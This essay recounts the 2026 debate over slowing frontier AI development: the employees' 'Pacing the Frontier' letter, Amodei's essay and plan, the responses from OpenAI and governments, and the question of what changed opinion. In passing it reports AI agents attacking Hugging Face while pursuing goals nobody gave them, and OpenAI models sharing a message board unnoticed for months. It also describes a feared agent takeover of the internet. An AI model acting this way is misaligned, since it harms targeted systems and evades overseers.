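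The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), by a group of forecasters and policy researchers, defines pacing as controlling when developers in a given territory build AI above a certain level of capability. It argues that the US government could already require this of American companies with little preparation. A reader objected that no law gives anyone the power to do so. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may also break antitrust law, which is why Amodei wants the government's help.

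An international halt would also need China, and officials would have to be able to verify compliance. Arms controllers could count missile silos by satellite, but outsiders currently cannot confirm even that a single American company has delayed a training run.

People's views on enforcement also depend on how dangerous they think AI is. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain should support a treaty with a one in ten chance of working, while someone who expects careful companies to succeed may think it a waste of time.

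### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attacks, employees of rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE counted 1,134 signatories, including staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Amodei also signed. Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories by the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

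*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a letter whose signatories feared that AI systems would soon do much of the research needed to build better AI, and that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways for everyone to slow down together.

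The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, so people who wanted a pause that week could sign alongside people who thought one might never be necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) noted that the signatories did not agree with one another. OpenAI was also cautious in its endorsement, as it believed that the world would need to slow AI's progress "at some point in the future".

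Even people who wanted an immediate slowdown had different reasons. In *We Should Slow Down* (2026), a writer who had missed the chance to sign because of a vacation worried mainly that rapid change would strain a fragile society. The writer blamed the hurry on competition and on the two leading companies' need to justify their valuations.

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), saved the launch-day list as *Pacing the Frontier*. On it, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signatories, withheld their names, and only 70 left a public comment. It is striking that so many employees preferred not to be seen supporting a mild request that chief executives had signed, though some may value their privacy.

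### Amodei's essay

Amodei went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly, though they need not stop training them. He said he had changed his mind because AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, as it was helping to build its own successors, and because agents in the attack on Hugging Face had cooperated on goals nobody had given them. He feared that a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

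He proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Amodei argued that a pause made little sense when people first called for one in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought an extra year or two would be valuable now because researchers could learn a great deal from current models. A supporter of the 2023 call could reply that companies and governments might have used those three years to build the means of slowing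 down that the employees were now requesting.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei the same day. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* (2026) also lists Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis as supporters of Amodei. Altman thought the companies could begin without waiting for new laws or an exemption from competition law. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

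Governments were less receptive. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's state-run Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. Romero found reactions ranging from accusations that the essay was marketing for Anthropic's upcoming share sale to complaints that pacing was nowhere near enough.

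In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the companies police themselves. Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Even if everyone agreed on the right speed, they would still have to decide who sets it and makes the companies comply.

### October to December 2026

In October, critics obtained a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. One dispute was over whether federal rules would override stricter state laws. One of the company's lobbyists publicly promised to revise the draft, according to the Chinese version of a UA.News report (2026). In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. The criticism seems to have changed the plan, though in 2025 Amodei had already opposed an attempt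 to override state laws.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller experiments continued. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training a new frontier model before using it to help build a more capable one. Amodei wanted a law making every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

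A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, which would rise as safety methods improve. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains that they hope to define these limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives each correct next word a probability of one in 20 has a perplexity of 20, and better models score lower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that companies calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons difficult.

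Anthropic and OpenAI now agreed that AI could advance too fast, but they still differed over who should prevent it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress for licensed auditors and a regulator that could block a dangerous model. OpenAI did not specify what the government should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

### What moved opinion

Chief executives Altman and Amodei both credit the summer's events with changing their views. Altman called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and soon afterwards said on a podcast that the world might have to pace AI development. He had long favoured rapid progress, so his change is better evidence of the incident's effect than Amodei's.

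Amodei had begun to change his position before July. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he complained that political institutions were far too slow for AI. By that month Anthropic had also promised to slow down if every rival did the same, which is close to what the Stop the AI Race marchers had demanded in March. The promise came before the attack, so the attack cannot explain it. The marchers' demand may not explain it either, since people inside the company had discussed conditional pauses for years.

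The employees' letter appeared only a week after OpenAI's disclosure. The organisers had to agree on a text and collect over 1,100 signatures at competing companies, so they may well have started before the disclosure, though the news could still have persuaded many people to sign. Alarm kept growing in August, when outsiders learned that OpenAI's models had shared a message board for months before anyone noticed (Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*, 2026).

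Outside pressure also increased before Amodei's essay. On 4 September, in a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI laws called on the companies to coordinate a slowdown. More radical campaigners may also have helped through a radical flank effect, but nobody has measured this.

The effect of internal criticism is even harder to isolate. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic shortly before the essay and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Over a thousand employees had signed the letter by then, but their chief executives supported it, so the letter does not show who persuaded whom. The list of signatures may also have revealed opinions without changing them. AE Studio's survey suggested that alignment researchers misjudge what their colleagues think, and a researcher who had kept quiet about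 wanting to slow down could now see how many others agreed.

The public record shows the order of events and the reasons people gave. To learn what changed their minds, researchers would need anonymous surveys of the same employees from before and after July, or the companies' internal messages.

### What stays out of sight

Private disputes that get settled leave little public record, in AI companies as in the peace movement. If a researcher persuades her manager to run another month of tests, the public may see only a later release date. A history of public splits can therefore make criticism look less effective than it is. It also leaves out employees who raised doubts, lost the argument and stayed.

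Commercial interest is harder still to separate from conviction. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that would protect it from competitors. Albergotti, a longtime technology reporter, thought the company's leaders were sincere. Both could be partly right, because people can come to believe what benefits them financially. The same suspicion applies to those who oppose slowing AI development. Jensen Huang, who rejected a slowdown, is chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that new models need.

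Sacrifices are better evidence of a company's caution than essays are. Amodei says that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026 and, by his own estimate, probably gave up much of a several-month lead.

The November delay shows how hard the checking is. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Its share price rose 16 percent on the day Amodei announced the delay, but a major stock index added the company the same day, which forced some funds to buy its shares. In *Same Song, New Ticker* (2026), a sceptical blogger pointed out that no outsider had seen the original training date. The blogger still believed Anthropic had postponed something, because in October the company had already told investors about a delay, in a document where a false statement could have brought legal penalties.
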